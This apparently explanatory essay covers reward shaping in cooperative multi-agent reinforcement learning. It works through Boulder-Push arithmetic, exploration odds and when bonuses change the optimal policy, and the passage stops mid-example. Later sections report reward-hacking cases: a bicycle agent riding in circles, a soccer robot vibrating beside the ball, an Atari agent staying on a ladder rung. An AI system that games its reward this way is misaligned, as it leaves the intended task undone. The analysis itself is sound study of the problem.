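# Reward shaping for cooperative tasks: do small intermediate rewards speed exploration without changing the optimal policy?

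## What is reward shaping, and how does the box-pushing example work?

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In many tasks the reward arrives only on success, and a program that starts out acting at random may never get that far. Reward shaping adds small rewards for progress along the way. Designers are especially tempted to use it when several programs have to succeed together, because they rarely do so by chance. The risk is that a program might learn to collect the progress rewards and do the task badly, or not at all.

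### Agents, policies and returns

The learner is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. *Efficient Exploration in Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, 2024) describes how the two interact. At each step, the agent observes the state, or current situation, of the environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. This cycle repeats until the episode ends. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

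Suppose a robot is in a corridor of four cells, with a charger in cell 4. The state is the cell the robot is in, and its two actions are left and right. Reaching the charger gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode; every other step gives 0. If the robot starts in cell 2, the policy "always go right" takes two steps and receives rewards of 0 and 1. A robot that first goes one cell left and then turns around takes four steps and receives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1.

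Both robots have earned 1 in total, though one of them wasted time. The return captures the difference. It is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with each later reward multiplied by a further power of a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, going straight to the charger has a return of 0.9, and the detour has 0.9³, or 0.729. The optimal policy is the one with the highest return, which here means going right every time. The closer γ is to 1, the less delay matters. At 0.99, a common choice, a reward 50 steps away keeps about 0.6 of its value.

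A robot that has never encountered the charger has none of this information. It has to try actions to find out which ones earn reward (exploration), and then use what it has found (exploitation). Training changes the policy over many episodes. The resulting learned policy may or may not be optimal.

### Several agents, one reward

In a cooperative task, two or more agents act at the same time in the same environment, and their policies together form the joint policy. *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard formal model, in which all agents share one reward. Each agent sees only part of the state and has to act on the history of its own observations. The team aims to find the joint policy with the highest expected return.

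The motivating case is a heavy object that two agents must lift. Each agent can learn to walk around by itself, but lifting works only if both stand next to the object and choose to pick it up at the same step. The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. With four actions each, two agents have 16 joint actions at every step and four agents have 256. A shared reward also creates a credit assignment problem. If the team receives a reward of 1 at the end of a long episode, it is hard to work out which agent's action at which step earned it.

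The natural reward for a task like this is sparse, meaning it is zero at almost every step and positive only on success. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2019) gives a typical example. Two agents share a 15×15 room with a heavy box that moves only when both push it in the same direction at once, and they receive a reward of 1000 if they get it to the wall within 300 steps. In the multi-rover task, one of the benchmarks in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026), a set number of rovers must observe a point of interest simultaneously, and the team gets no feedback on its performance until the episode ends.

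Designers like such rewards because a condition like "the box is at the wall" is easy to state and easy for a program to check. The agents can earn the 1000 only by doing what the designer wanted, and the designer doesn't need to know how they should do it.

Schäfer gives the example of a maze whose goal lies behind a locked door. The agent must first find a key, but it can't learn that the key matters until it has used it to open the door and reached the goal. If it picks up the key but doesn't reach the goal, it gets no sign that picking up the key was useful. In a cooperative task, the agents must also take the decisive step together.

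### Adding the bonus

Reward shaping fills in the silence. At every step the designer adds a second number to the first:

shaped reward = task reward + bonus

The task reward defines the task. The bonus is meant to guide learning, and it can be negative, in which case it is a penalty. Because a return is a sum of rewards, the return that the agent maximises is the task return plus the discounted total of the bonuses. The learning algorithm uses this combined total, which doesn't show how much came from the task and how much from the bonuses.

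Many cooperative benchmarks have both sparse and dense reward versions. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a two-agent box task. Its sparse version gives a reward only when the box reaches the wall, while its dense version also gives up to six checkpoint rewards as the box gets closer. A newer environment, CoopPush, from *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026), gives a reward when a boulder reaches a landmark it has not yet visited. It can also give a reward based on the change in distance between each boulder and its nearest unvisited landmark.

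The vocabulary is not quite settled. The documentation of MiniHack's *Boxoban*, a puzzle in which a single agent pushes four boulders onto four goals, gives +1 for finishing and +0.1 for each boulder that reaches a goal, and it applies the words "shaped reward" to the 0.1 alone. The more useful sense is the sum, because the sum is what the agent learns from. (MiniHack also takes 0.1 back if the agent pushes a boulder off its goal again.)

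### Boulder-Push

Boulder-Push is a small cooperative task with a built-in bonus, simple enough to work through by hand. Schäfer, Storkey and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained teams on one task and tested how well the teams adapted to others.

Two agents and a box start at random positions on a grid. The training grid is 8×8, and the test grids include 12×12 and 20×20. At the start of each episode, the environment randomly picks the direction the box must move and the distance to its goal. The box can move only in that direction, and only when both agents walk into it from the opposite side at the same step.

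Each agent has four actions: up, down, left and right. It cannot wait, so an agent that reaches the box early must either step away and come back or push against a box that will not move. Each agent sees a 9×9 window centred on itself, which shows the box and any other agents within it, and always receives the required direction as input. The window reaches four cells each way, so an agent in a corner of the 8×8 grid sees 25 of the 64 cells. An episode ends when the box reaches its goal or after 50 steps.

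Agents receive +1 for bringing the box to its goal and +0.1 for every forward push. According to the paper, the smaller reward is "intended to simplify the exploration of agents to discover the optimal policy". By that account, the +1 is the task reward and the +0.1 is a bonus. Other researchers have since used modified versions of the task. For example, *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) keeps the 0.1 for a joint push and, like several other versions, adds a small penalty for pushing alone.

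These rules do not settle whether the final push, which brings the box to the goal, pays 1 or 1.1, but a figure in another paper strongly suggests 1.1. In *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022) used an 8×8 version in which the goal is the edge of the grid. They put the expected return of the optimal joint policy at 1.35 for each agent, made up of 1 for completing the task and 0.35 for an average of 3.5 pushes. That sum works only if every push earns 0.1, including the last. If the last push paid a flat 1, the average return would be 1.25. The average of 3.5 pushes also fits the size of the grid. The box takes up one row and the agents behind it another, which leaves at most six cells to cover, and distances of one to six cells, all equally likely, average 3.5. Neither paper states the rule for the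 last push, so the 1.1 is an inference from this arithmetic.

The same figure shows that the rewards are per agent, and Schäfer and colleagues stated explicitly in 2023 that each agent receives 0.1 for a push and 1 at the goal. Because a push succeeds only when all agents take part, they always receive the same rewards as each other for progress and for success, and the task fits the shared-reward model. However, per-agent rewards make published scores awkward to compare. Schäfer and colleagues' 2022 paper adds up the returns of all agents, so the perfect play that Christianos and colleagues score as 1.35 would appear there as 2.70.

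Here is one episode in full. The box starts three cells from its goal, and the agents need four steps to get into position behind it. Each agent receives:

| Step | What happens | Task reward | Bonus | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Both agents walk to the box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | First push | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | Second push | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 7 | Third push, box at goal | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

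The 2022 paper that introduced the task uses γ = 0.99 in its experiments, so the return from the task reward alone is 0.99⁶, about 0.941. The three bonuses add 0.1 × (0.99⁴ + 0.99⁵ + 0.99⁶), about 0.285. The shaped return is therefore about 1.227 per agent, compared with 1.3 without discounting.

The bonus for a single push is small, a tenth of the task reward, but the total grows with the distance the box must travel. On the 8×8 grid, bonuses make up 0.35 of a perfect team's average undiscounted return of 1.35, or roughly a quarter. If the larger grids draw their distances in the same way, the average is 5.5 pushes on the 12×12 grid and 9.5 on the 20×20 grid. On the 20×20 grid, the bonuses would average 0.95 against a task reward of 1, nearly half of what a perfect team earns.

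### The best policy and the policy that training finds

The stated purpose of the +0.1 bonus is to help agents "discover the optimal policy". This assumes both that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged and that training will find it. The two assumptions need different kinds of evidence.

Whether a bonus changes the optimal policy depends only on the environment, the rewards and the discount factor, not on the learning algorithm. In principle, one could check by computing the return of every joint policy with and without the bonus and seeing whether the same policy is best in both cases. For example, if agents received a bonus at every step for standing next to the box, standing there could earn a higher return than finishing the task. Potential-based bonuses, which derive from a score or "potential" attached to each state, are designed to prevent this.

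Whether a bonus changes the learned policy also depends on the algorithm, the amount of random exploration, the length of training, and luck, since two runs with identical rewards can produce different policies. Having several agents makes this worse. Suppose both agents in Boulder-Push have settled into wandering far from the box. Their return is zero, but neither can improve it by changing its own behaviour, because one agent cannot move the box alone. A joint policy like this, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, is called a Nash equilibrium. The optimal joint policy is also a Nash equilibrium, but an agent that considers only what it could gain by itself has no reason to leave the bad equilibrium for the optimal one.

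Agents might therefore still learn a poor policy even if a bonus leaves the optimal one unchanged. A bonus might also change the optimal policy slightly and yet produce agents that do the task far better, because without it they never finished the task at all.

The usual score in Boulder-Push combines task reward and bonus, so it may not distinguish these cases. Suppose the box always starts six cells from its goal, and a team averages an undiscounted return of 0.4 per agent. The agents may be pushing the box four cells in every episode without ever finishing, or they may be finishing one episode in four, for a return of 1.6, and never moving the box in the other three. The shaped return is the same either way, but the average task reward is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

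## Why does a small bonus help agents find a rare joint success?

A small bonus helps because agents that act at random earn it far sooner than they reach the goal. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to the bonus more likely, and those actions bring the agents closer to the goal. How much this helps depends on how many agents must act together, how many times they must do so, and how much of the task the bonus covers.

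### The chance of a first reward

Suppose the two agents in Boulder-Push are behind the box, and each independently picks one of its four moves at random. Each walks forward with probability 1/4, so both walk forward together with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. If the goal is three cells away, the chance of three joint pushes in a row is (1/16)³, or 1/4,096.

An event with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average. If an attempt counts as over when the agents first fail to push together, the team needs an average of 4,096 attempts to get its first reward when only the goal is rewarded, but 16 when every joint push is rewarded. If the goal is six cells away, the longest distance on the 8×8 grid, the average rises to almost 17 million with the goal reward alone and stays at 16 with the push reward.

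Agents learn nothing from attempts that bring no reward. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) illustrates the problem with a chain of N states. At each step, one of two actions moves the agent forward, and only the last state gives a reward. Until the agent first reaches that state, it has no reason to prefer either action, so every attempt has the same probability of success, 2^−(N−1). Three joint pushes have the same probability as reaching the end of a 13-state chain, 2^−12.

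The bonus also helps agents build on a successful push. Suppose that agents who have earned 0.1 for a push always repeat it when they are back in the same position. They take 16 attempts on average to find the first push. They then begin every attempt with it and only have to find the second push, and later the third, each with probability 1/16. On average, they reach a goal three cells away on about the 46th attempt and one six cells away on about the 91st. The number of attempts therefore grows roughly in proportion to the distance, instead of multiplying by 16 with each extra cell.

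*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) proves a similar contrast for a chain task. The expected amount of training needed grows at least exponentially with the length of the chain without shaping, but only linearly with a learned bonus and an extra reward for exploring.

The Boulder-Push figures rest on strong assumptions. The agents actually start at random positions and have to find their places behind the box, which makes even the first bonus rarer than 1 in 16. But a missed push leaves the box where it is, and the agents have 50 steps to try again. If they never lost their places, random moves would produce at least one push in 96% of episodes, at least three in 61%, and at least six in 9%, even without a bonus. Real agents can't wait in place, so they keep wandering off, and the actual odds are somewhere between these extremes. The ratio of 4,096 to 16 shows how quickly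 joint tasks become hard, but not how much training time a bonus will save.

A joint success is harder to find with more agents. If each agent picks one of four moves at random, n agents all push together with probability 1/4ⁿ, which is 1/256 for four agents. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* also points out that n agents and a box on an L×L grid have L^(2(n+1)) possible arrangements, although the reward depends only on the box's L² possible positions. An 8×8 grid has about 262,000 arrangements for two agents and more than a billion for four, but only 64 box positions either way. A bonus for moving the box rewards progress through those 64 positions, regardless of where the agents are.

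*Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Morris, Barrett and Pretorius, 2022) gives an extreme example. Eight robots start out attached to a large box. Each robot has nine actions, since it can stay put, or move or "power move" in any of four directions. The box moves only if all eight power move in the same direction, which robots choosing actions at random do with probability 4/9 × (1/9)⁷, or about 9.3 × 10⁻⁸ per step. The paper concludes that the robots need about 10⁸ steps before they can expect any reward. That seems to be a slip, since the reciprocal of the probability is about 1.1 × 10⁷. Either number of steps is far too many for practical training.

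### How value spreads backwards

After the first reward arrives, the algorithm still has to connect it to the actions that made it possible. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, stores an estimate Q for each action in each state. The estimate stands for the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. After every step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards a target:

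target = reward just received + γ × highest Q in the new state

Every Q-value starts at zero. When a reward arrives, it raises the estimate only for the action immediately before it. The next time the agent follows the same path, the action before that one gets a higher target, because it leads to a state that now has a positive estimate. So value spreads backwards from the reward, one step per run.

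The table covers a Boulder-Push team whose box starts three cells from the goal. For simplicity, the two agents are treated as one learner that chooses a joint action, γ is 0.99, and each update fully replaces the old estimate with its target. Each cell lists the estimates for "both push" when the box is three, two and one cells from the goal.

| What has happened so far | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
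|---|---|---|
| Only failed attempts | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| One push, then the agents wander off | 0, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0 |
| First complete run | 0, 0, 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 1.1 |
| Second complete run | 0, 0.99, 1 | 0.199, 1.189, 1.1 |
| Third complete run | 0.980, 0.99, 1 | 1.277, 1.189, 1.1 |

Without the bonus, the estimate for the first push stays at zero until the team has completed the task three times. With the bonus, the estimate is positive after one push, even if the team has never completed the task. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore push again the next time it stands behind the box.

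In practice each agent usually learns separately, and its partner's behaviour weakens the signal. If the partner moves at random, an agent that pushes earns 0.1 only a quarter of the time, or 0.025 on average. Its other moves earn nothing, so pushing still earns the most on average. Neural networks also change their estimates in small steps, so one bonus is rarely enough to change behaviour.

Many algorithms carry rewards back more than one step at a time. In Boulder-Push, Schäfer and colleagues used one that computes returns over five steps, so a reward at the goal can reach several earlier pushes at once. With such short distances, the bonus probably helps more by making the first reward easier to find than by speeding its spread to earlier steps.

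Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) isolated the backward spread of value in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* by analysing value iteration. This procedure is given the rules of the environment and updates every state in each sweep, so it never has to find a reward by chance. If only the goal gives a reward, the number of sweeps needed to find a route from the start equals the distance to the goal, which is eight steps in their example maze. If the route also has rewarded checkpoints that the agent can pass only once, the number falls to the largest gap between them, which is three.

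The positions of the box in Boulder-Push work like such checkpoints, because the box never moves back. In the seven-step episode of the previous section, the agents walked for four steps and then pushed three times. By this measure the bonus reduces the number of sweeps from seven to five, because the first push, at step five, is the first step that earns a reward. If the goal were 18 cells from the box, the bonus would reduce the number from 22 to five. The bonus does not help the agents reach the box.

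### Theories of the speed-up

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, had already generalized this gap as the reward horizon, roughly the number of steps an agent must look ahead to tell which action is best now. A task has a reward horizon of h if, in every state the optimal policy visits, finding the best plan for the next h steps is enough to identify the right first action. The best plan must also outperform the alternatives by enough, relative to the randomness in their returns, for the agent to detect the difference in a reasonable number of trials.

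Their algorithm tries every plan of length h from a state, keeps the first action of the best one and moves on. In a deterministic environment with A actions, there are Aʰ plans. Two agents behind the box have 16 joint actions. With the bonus, looking one step ahead is enough, so the algorithm tries 16 plans. Without it, and with the goal three cells away, the algorithm has to look three steps ahead and try 16³ = 4,096 plans. These are the same figures as before, but here they count the plans a deliberate search has to try.

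Laud and DeJong proved that this algorithm's learning time is exponential in the reward horizon and depends on the number of states a good policy is likely to visit, not on the total number of states. That is encouraging for cooperative tasks, where the total grows rapidly as agents are added. But the number of joint actions, A, also grows with the number of agents. Four agents have 256 joint actions, so learning is slow even with a reward horizon of one.

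Another test used ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker, which took about 30 actions per episode. With a shaping bonus after every action, the walker first averaged 11 metres after 1,400 episodes. It took 2,700 episodes when it received the average bonus every five actions, 4,500 when it received the average every 15 actions, and 7,000 with no bonus. The order matches the theory's prediction, but the increase is far from exponential. The test also changed more than the delay. Each delayed bonus was the average over the interval, not the sum, so walkers with longer intervals received less bonus in total.

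*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) examines how many states a learner can ignore if it has a good estimate of the best return obtainable from each state. The estimate may be wrong, but the true value must never exceed β times the estimate, for some factor β of at least 1. The proof covers a single learner with a finite number of states and rewards between 0 and 1.

Their algorithm starts from a standard method that gives extra credit to rarely tried actions. It scales this credit by the hint and caps every value estimate at β times the hint, whereas Boulder-Push simply adds its 0.1 to the reward. If an action leads somewhere whose cap is below what the agent can get elsewhere, the agent soon stops trying it, and so stops visiting any states it could reach only through such actions.

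The result is a bound on regret, the total return lost over T episodes compared with always playing the optimal policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its main term is

L × β × M × √(S′ × A × T)

where L is the length of an episode, M is the largest hint, A is the number of actions and S′ is the number of states that the hint could not rule out. Without a hint, the corresponding term has L² in place of L × β × M, and it counts every state. Part of this gain needs no insight into the task. If the goal pays 1 and nothing else pays, a designer can safely set the hint to 1 everywhere. With 50-step episodes, that alone makes the term 50 times smaller. The reduction from all states to S′ is what requires real knowledge of where the goal lies.

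Experiments in simulated mazes supported this. In a corridor with the start in the middle and the goal at one end, the hint let the agent rule out the wrong half and avoid a lot of exploration. The gain was much smaller in a corridor with only one way to go. But the hints in these tests were distorted copies of the true optimal values, which a designer facing a new task wouldn't have. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) derives a regret bound for bonuses that a program builds from recorded data. That bound is also lower when the best action is clearly better than the alternatives.

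*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) provides the closest match so far between theory and practice. It starts with a worst case much like the box calculation. If only one sequence of T actions earns a reward, a learner with A choices at each step may have to try almost all Aᵀ sequences. Real tasks are often far easier. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, the worst case is more than 10²⁵ steps of learning, but the popular algorithms PPO and DQN each solved it in under 1.5 million.

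To explain the difference, they studied a simple planner that tries each short sequence of actions, plays randomly from there to the end of the episode several times, and compares the average returns. Their "effective horizon" combines the length of those sequences with the number of random playouts needed to tell them apart. The effective horizon is about as long as the task when the only reward comes at the end of a single correct sequence, but it barely depends on the task's length when every correct action earns a reward.

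It also stays short if the agent receives all those small rewards in one sum at the end of the episode. In Laud and DeJong's account, by contrast, the delay itself is the problem. The planner depends on partial credit, which can make one opening score slightly better than another under random play. By this measure, a Boulder-Push team that received its 0.1 per push only at the end of the episode would still have a useful signal.

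Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 77 shaped versions of 33 small grid tasks, comparing the predicted change in training time with the actual change. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, so the measure is a rough guide to whether a particular bonus will help. An older measure had a correlation of 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN. All the tasks had a single agent and no randomness after the start, so the result does not carry over directly to teams whose members learn at the same time.

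Some bonuses also change while the agent learns. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods that adjust rewards during training and says the relationship between the speed of adjustment and the learner's stability is unresolved.

### When the bonus does not help

The bonus helps only if agents first earn it by chance, and sometimes they can't. Morris and colleagues offered their eight robots a reward for moving the box closer to the edge, but the robots took about 11 million steps to earn it. The researchers therefore added demonstrations, mixing 100 steps of expert behaviour into every 500 steps of the robots' own experience. This worked smoothly for the one value-based method they tested but made training very unstable for the others.

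Another remedy is to make random agents less likely to get in each other's way. *Efficient Training in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ge and Ji, 2024) used a box task in which the agents cannot sense one another. They receive a reward for moving the box closer to the goal, but early in training they often push from opposite sides and the box hardly moves. Ge and Ji gave all agents the same random number at each step and had them use it to choose where to push, so that their random choices tended to agree. If two Boulder-Push agents always made the same random move, they would push together a quarter of the time instead of one time in 16.

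Even an accurate bonus may add little if finding a first success isn't the learner's main difficulty. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a trading game whose optimal solution the researchers could calculate exactly. They turned that solution into a bonus and trained PPO with and without it in five matched pairs of runs. The average payoff was 1.57 higher with the bonus (95% interval −5.00 to 8.14), which is not a reliable gain, although five pairs are too few to rule out a useful one. The game already gave a reward at every step, so there was no rare first success for the bonus to bring forward. The bonus also made the reward vary about 75% more from step to step. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the benefit also depends on the learner's initial value estimates.

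Intermediate rewards can also steer agents away from the goal, and in joint tasks a small penalty is enough to do this. In the version of Boulder-Push in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, agents get a reward of 0.1 for a joint push and a penalty of 0.02 for a solo push. If only the agent that pushes is penalised, and its partner moves at random, pushing earns an average of 0.1 × 1/4 − 0.02 × 3/4 = 0.01. If the penalty were above about 0.033, this average would be negative, and each agent would learn to stop pushing before the pair had learned to push together. The researchers say they modified some of their games so that the average learning signal favours cooperation at the start of training.

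Zhai and colleagues trained a single Q-learning agent on a small Pacman game with +10 for winning and −10 for losing. After 1,000 episodes, the agent won 0.6% of games. With an added +1 for each piece of food, which it must eat to win, it won 78%. When it also received +1 for every step it survived, it won only 2.5%, because it concentrated on dodging the ghost and neglected the food. By 2,500 episodes, the agent without any bonus had caught up, winning 96% of games compared with 98.4% for the food bonus, while the agent with the survival bonus won only 12.9%.

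## When does a bonus for progress change what the best policy is?

The Pacman agent that dodged the ghost and neglected its food may have been following the best policy for its reward. Before discounting, ten more steps of dodging gave as much reward as a win, and winning ended the game. A training run cannot show whether an agent is stuck or is correctly maximising a badly chosen reward, but in a small task we can tell by calculating the best policy. The calculations below find that policy for a given shaped reward, and ignore whether any algorithm would learn it.

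### Why the Boulder-Push bonus is harmless

In Boulder-Push, the box moves in only one direction. If it starts d cells from its goal, every team that finishes collects the 0.1 bonus d times. Without discounting, the bonus therefore adds the same amount to the return of every team that finishes and less to the return of any team that does not.

Discounting makes the timing of rewards matter, but the bonus still leaves the best policies unchanged. Once both agents are behind the box, they can push at every step, so a team that first pushes at step t can finish at step t + d − 1 at the earliest. To get the goal reward as early as possible, the team must get behind the box as fast as it can and then push without a break. This plan also collects every bonus at the earliest possible step, so no plan with a smaller discounted goal reward can earn more from bonuses.

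The size of the bonus doesn't matter to this argument. A bonus of 10 per push would leave the best policy unchanged, just as 0.1 does, because the only way to collect it is to do the task.

The argument assumes that the agents know where the box is, but each agent sees only a 9×9 window. Suppose the box is equally likely to be in either of two places, both equally far from the agents, but one is a single push from the goal and the other is six pushes away. Once the agents are in position, the task reward alone is worth 1 for the place nearer the goal and 0.951 for the farther one (with γ = 0.99), so the team should look in the nearer place first. With the bonus, the values are 1.1 and 1.536, so the team should look in the farther place first. The bonus therefore changes the optimal policy, but if looking in the wrong place adds five steps, the change lowers the expected task return by only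 about 0.001, which is too little for any experiment to detect.

### Loops

Now change one rule, so that the team can move the box backwards at no cost and still earn 0.1 each time it moves forwards. The box is one push from the goal. Finishing pays the task reward G plus the bonus b and ends the episode. Alternatively, the team can move the box back and push it forward again, a loop that takes c steps and pays b on its last step. If the episode has no time limit, looping forever is worth

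bγ^(c−1) + bγ^(2c−1) + bγ^(3c−1) + … = bγ^(c−1) / (1 − γ^c)

and looping beats finishing when this exceeds G + b. The same condition decides whether a single loop is worth making before finishing. After that loop the team is back where it started, facing the same choice, so if one loop is worth making then so is the next, and the team never finishes.

With b = 0.1, G = 1 and γ = 0.99, finishing is worth 1.1. An eight-step loop is worth 1.21 and a nine-step loop 1.07, so loops of up to eight steps are worth more than finishing. If the agents could pull the box back from where they stand, the loop would take two steps and be worth 4.97, more than four times as much as finishing.

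Boulder-Push episodes last at most 50 steps, and this deadline affects whether a bonus changes the best policy. The table covers a team that is one push from the goal with 50 steps left. The last two columns are calculated without discounting.

| Steps per loop | Loop forever, γ = 0.99 | Loop for 50 steps, never finish | Loop, then finish just in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.97 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.46 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
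| 8 | 1.21 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 1.07 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Finish at once | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The team's best plan is to loop until time has almost run out and then push the box to the goal. This earns more than finishing at once for any loop that fits into the first 49 steps. If looping meant never finishing, only loops of up to four steps would earn more than finishing at once.

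Without discounting, the stalling team's plan is still optimal for the task, because the task reward is 1 whether the box arrives at step 1 or step 49. With γ = 0.99, the plan is no longer optimal, because a team that makes 24 two-step loops and finishes at step 49 earns a discounted task return of 0.617 instead of 1. That team also has no time left to recover if the last push goes wrong. To follow the plan, the agents must know how much time remains. Boulder-Push does not show them the step number, although the recurrent networks that Schäfer and colleagues used have a memory and could in principle learn to count steps.

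The eight-step limit applies only to loops that earn a single bonus. Suppose the agents can't pull the box and have to walk round it to push it back. On open floor, the shortest loop is four steps round, one push back, four steps round and one push forward. This earns 0.1 every ten steps, and repeating it forever is worth less than finishing. If the team pushes the box back two cells instead, the loop takes 12 steps and earns 0.1 twice, and repeating it forever is worth 1.58, more than finishing. The agents walk eight steps per loop however far they push the box, so longer pushes earn more bonuses per step. A designer who checked only the shortest loop would therefore wrongly conclude that this reward was safe.

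In the field's best-known example of a reward loop, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first experiments rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* reports this result in a passage reproduced in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on reward shaping.

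On a circle of radius r that does not enclose the goal, each lap brings the bicycle 2r closer to the goal and then takes it 2r further away. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained and moving away is not penalised, each lap gives reward for 40 to 100 metres of progress. Riding straight at the goal gives about three times as much reward per metre ridden, but that reward stops on arrival, while circling keeps producing it. Later accounts have changed the story slightly. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), for instance, has the bicycle riding in small circles for infinite reward, but the original circles were up to 100 metres across.

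The quoted passage shows that circling earned reward, but not that it earned more than arriving would have. In Klassen's toy version, it does. Every step carries a penalty of 1, every step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal earns 100, with no discounting and no deadline. A step forward nets 2 and a step back loses 1, so each round trip leaves the bicycle 1 better off. After 100 round trips it has earned as much as the reward for reaching the goal, and it can keep going. If the bonus were 2 instead of 3, the round trip would net nothing and there would be no incentive to circle. The incentive depends on the total of all rewards and penalties around the loop.

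This suggests making the penalty for undoing progress equal to the bonus for making it. MiniHack, for example, subtracts 0.1 when an agent pushes a boulder off its goal, so an agent that pushes a boulder on and off forever never collects more than the 0.1 it would have received by leaving the boulder in place. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, traced several well-known shaping failures to bonuses without this property and worked out the general, potential-based form of the solution.

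A bonus for being in a state, rather than for reaching it, creates a one-step loop because agents can collect it again by staying put. If agents received a bonus of b for every step they stood beside the box and could stay there indefinitely, their total discounted bonus would be b/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this is 100b, so any bonus above 0.01 would exceed a goal reward of 1. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an example from a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. These functions rewarded states where a real reward seemed to be near. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to fetch a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. It could collect the learned reward there repeatedly, whereas completing the level ended the game.

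The other standard example is a soccer robot that received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* credits the story to Ng, Harada and Russell. Unlike in box-pushing, reaching the goal in soccer does not end the game, so the two behaviors should be compared by their average reward per step. If each touch gave a reward of 0.1 and the robot touched the ball every two steps, it would collect 0.05 per step. With a reward of 1 per goal, the team would have to score at least once every 20 steps to match that.

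However, a player that stays near the ball is not always following its best policy. In *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016), a simulated striker also ended up standing on the ball to collect small rewards, but a differently trained striker scored far more goals and earned a higher average reward, so the first was stuck on a worse policy.

### Detours

A bonus that the team can collect only once cannot create a loop, but it can still be worth going out of the way for. Suppose the designer marks a cell on the grid, perhaps because it is a good place from which to approach the box, and pays the team 0.1 the first time it passes. The team can take G now, or take b now and G after a delay of k steps. The detour is better when

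b + γ^k G > G, or b > G(1 − γ^k)

With the usual numbers, a delay of 10 steps reduces the return by 0.096, and one of 11 steps reduces it by 0.105. A bonus of 0.1 therefore justifies a detour of up to 10 steps, a fifth of the longest possible episode.

A bonus early in a long task can justify a longer detour than one of the same size near the end, because delaying a distant goal's reward loses less present value. If the goal is 20 steps away and the bonus is available immediately, the condition becomes b > γ²⁰G(1 − γ^k), and the same 0.1 justifies a detour of 12 steps.

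The closer the discount factor γ is to 1, the longer the detour a bonus can justify. With the goal reward available now, a bonus of 0.1 justifies a delay of up to two steps at γ = 0.95, ten at 0.99 and 105 at 0.999. Designers still choose a γ close to 1 so that distant goals influence the agent's choices. A higher γ also lowers the bonus needed to make looping better than finishing. A two-step loop beats finishing when b exceeds about 0.021 at γ = 0.99, and about 0.002 at γ = 0.999. With no discounting, any positive bonus justifies any detour that still leaves time to finish.

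The same rule applies to penalties with the sign reversed, so avoiding a penalty p is worth a delay of k steps when p exceeds G(1 − γ^k). In some of the test tasks that Schäfer and colleagues built, agents lose 0.01 for an unsuccessful push. With a goal reward of 1, that penalty equals the loss from exactly one step of delay, so it can hardly change the best policy.

A detour can do less harm than a loop. The ten-step detour lowers the discounted task return from 1 to 0.904, but the team still completes the task. A designer might accept that loss if the team would not learn without the bonus.

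### Partial credit

In the published version of Boulder-Push, a team never has to choose between making progress and finishing. Suppose instead that the box is six cells from the goal and can go down either of two lanes. In the safe lane, it always moves three cells and then jams permanently. In the risky lane, it reaches the goal with probability p; otherwise, it slides out of reach on the first push and the team earns nothing.

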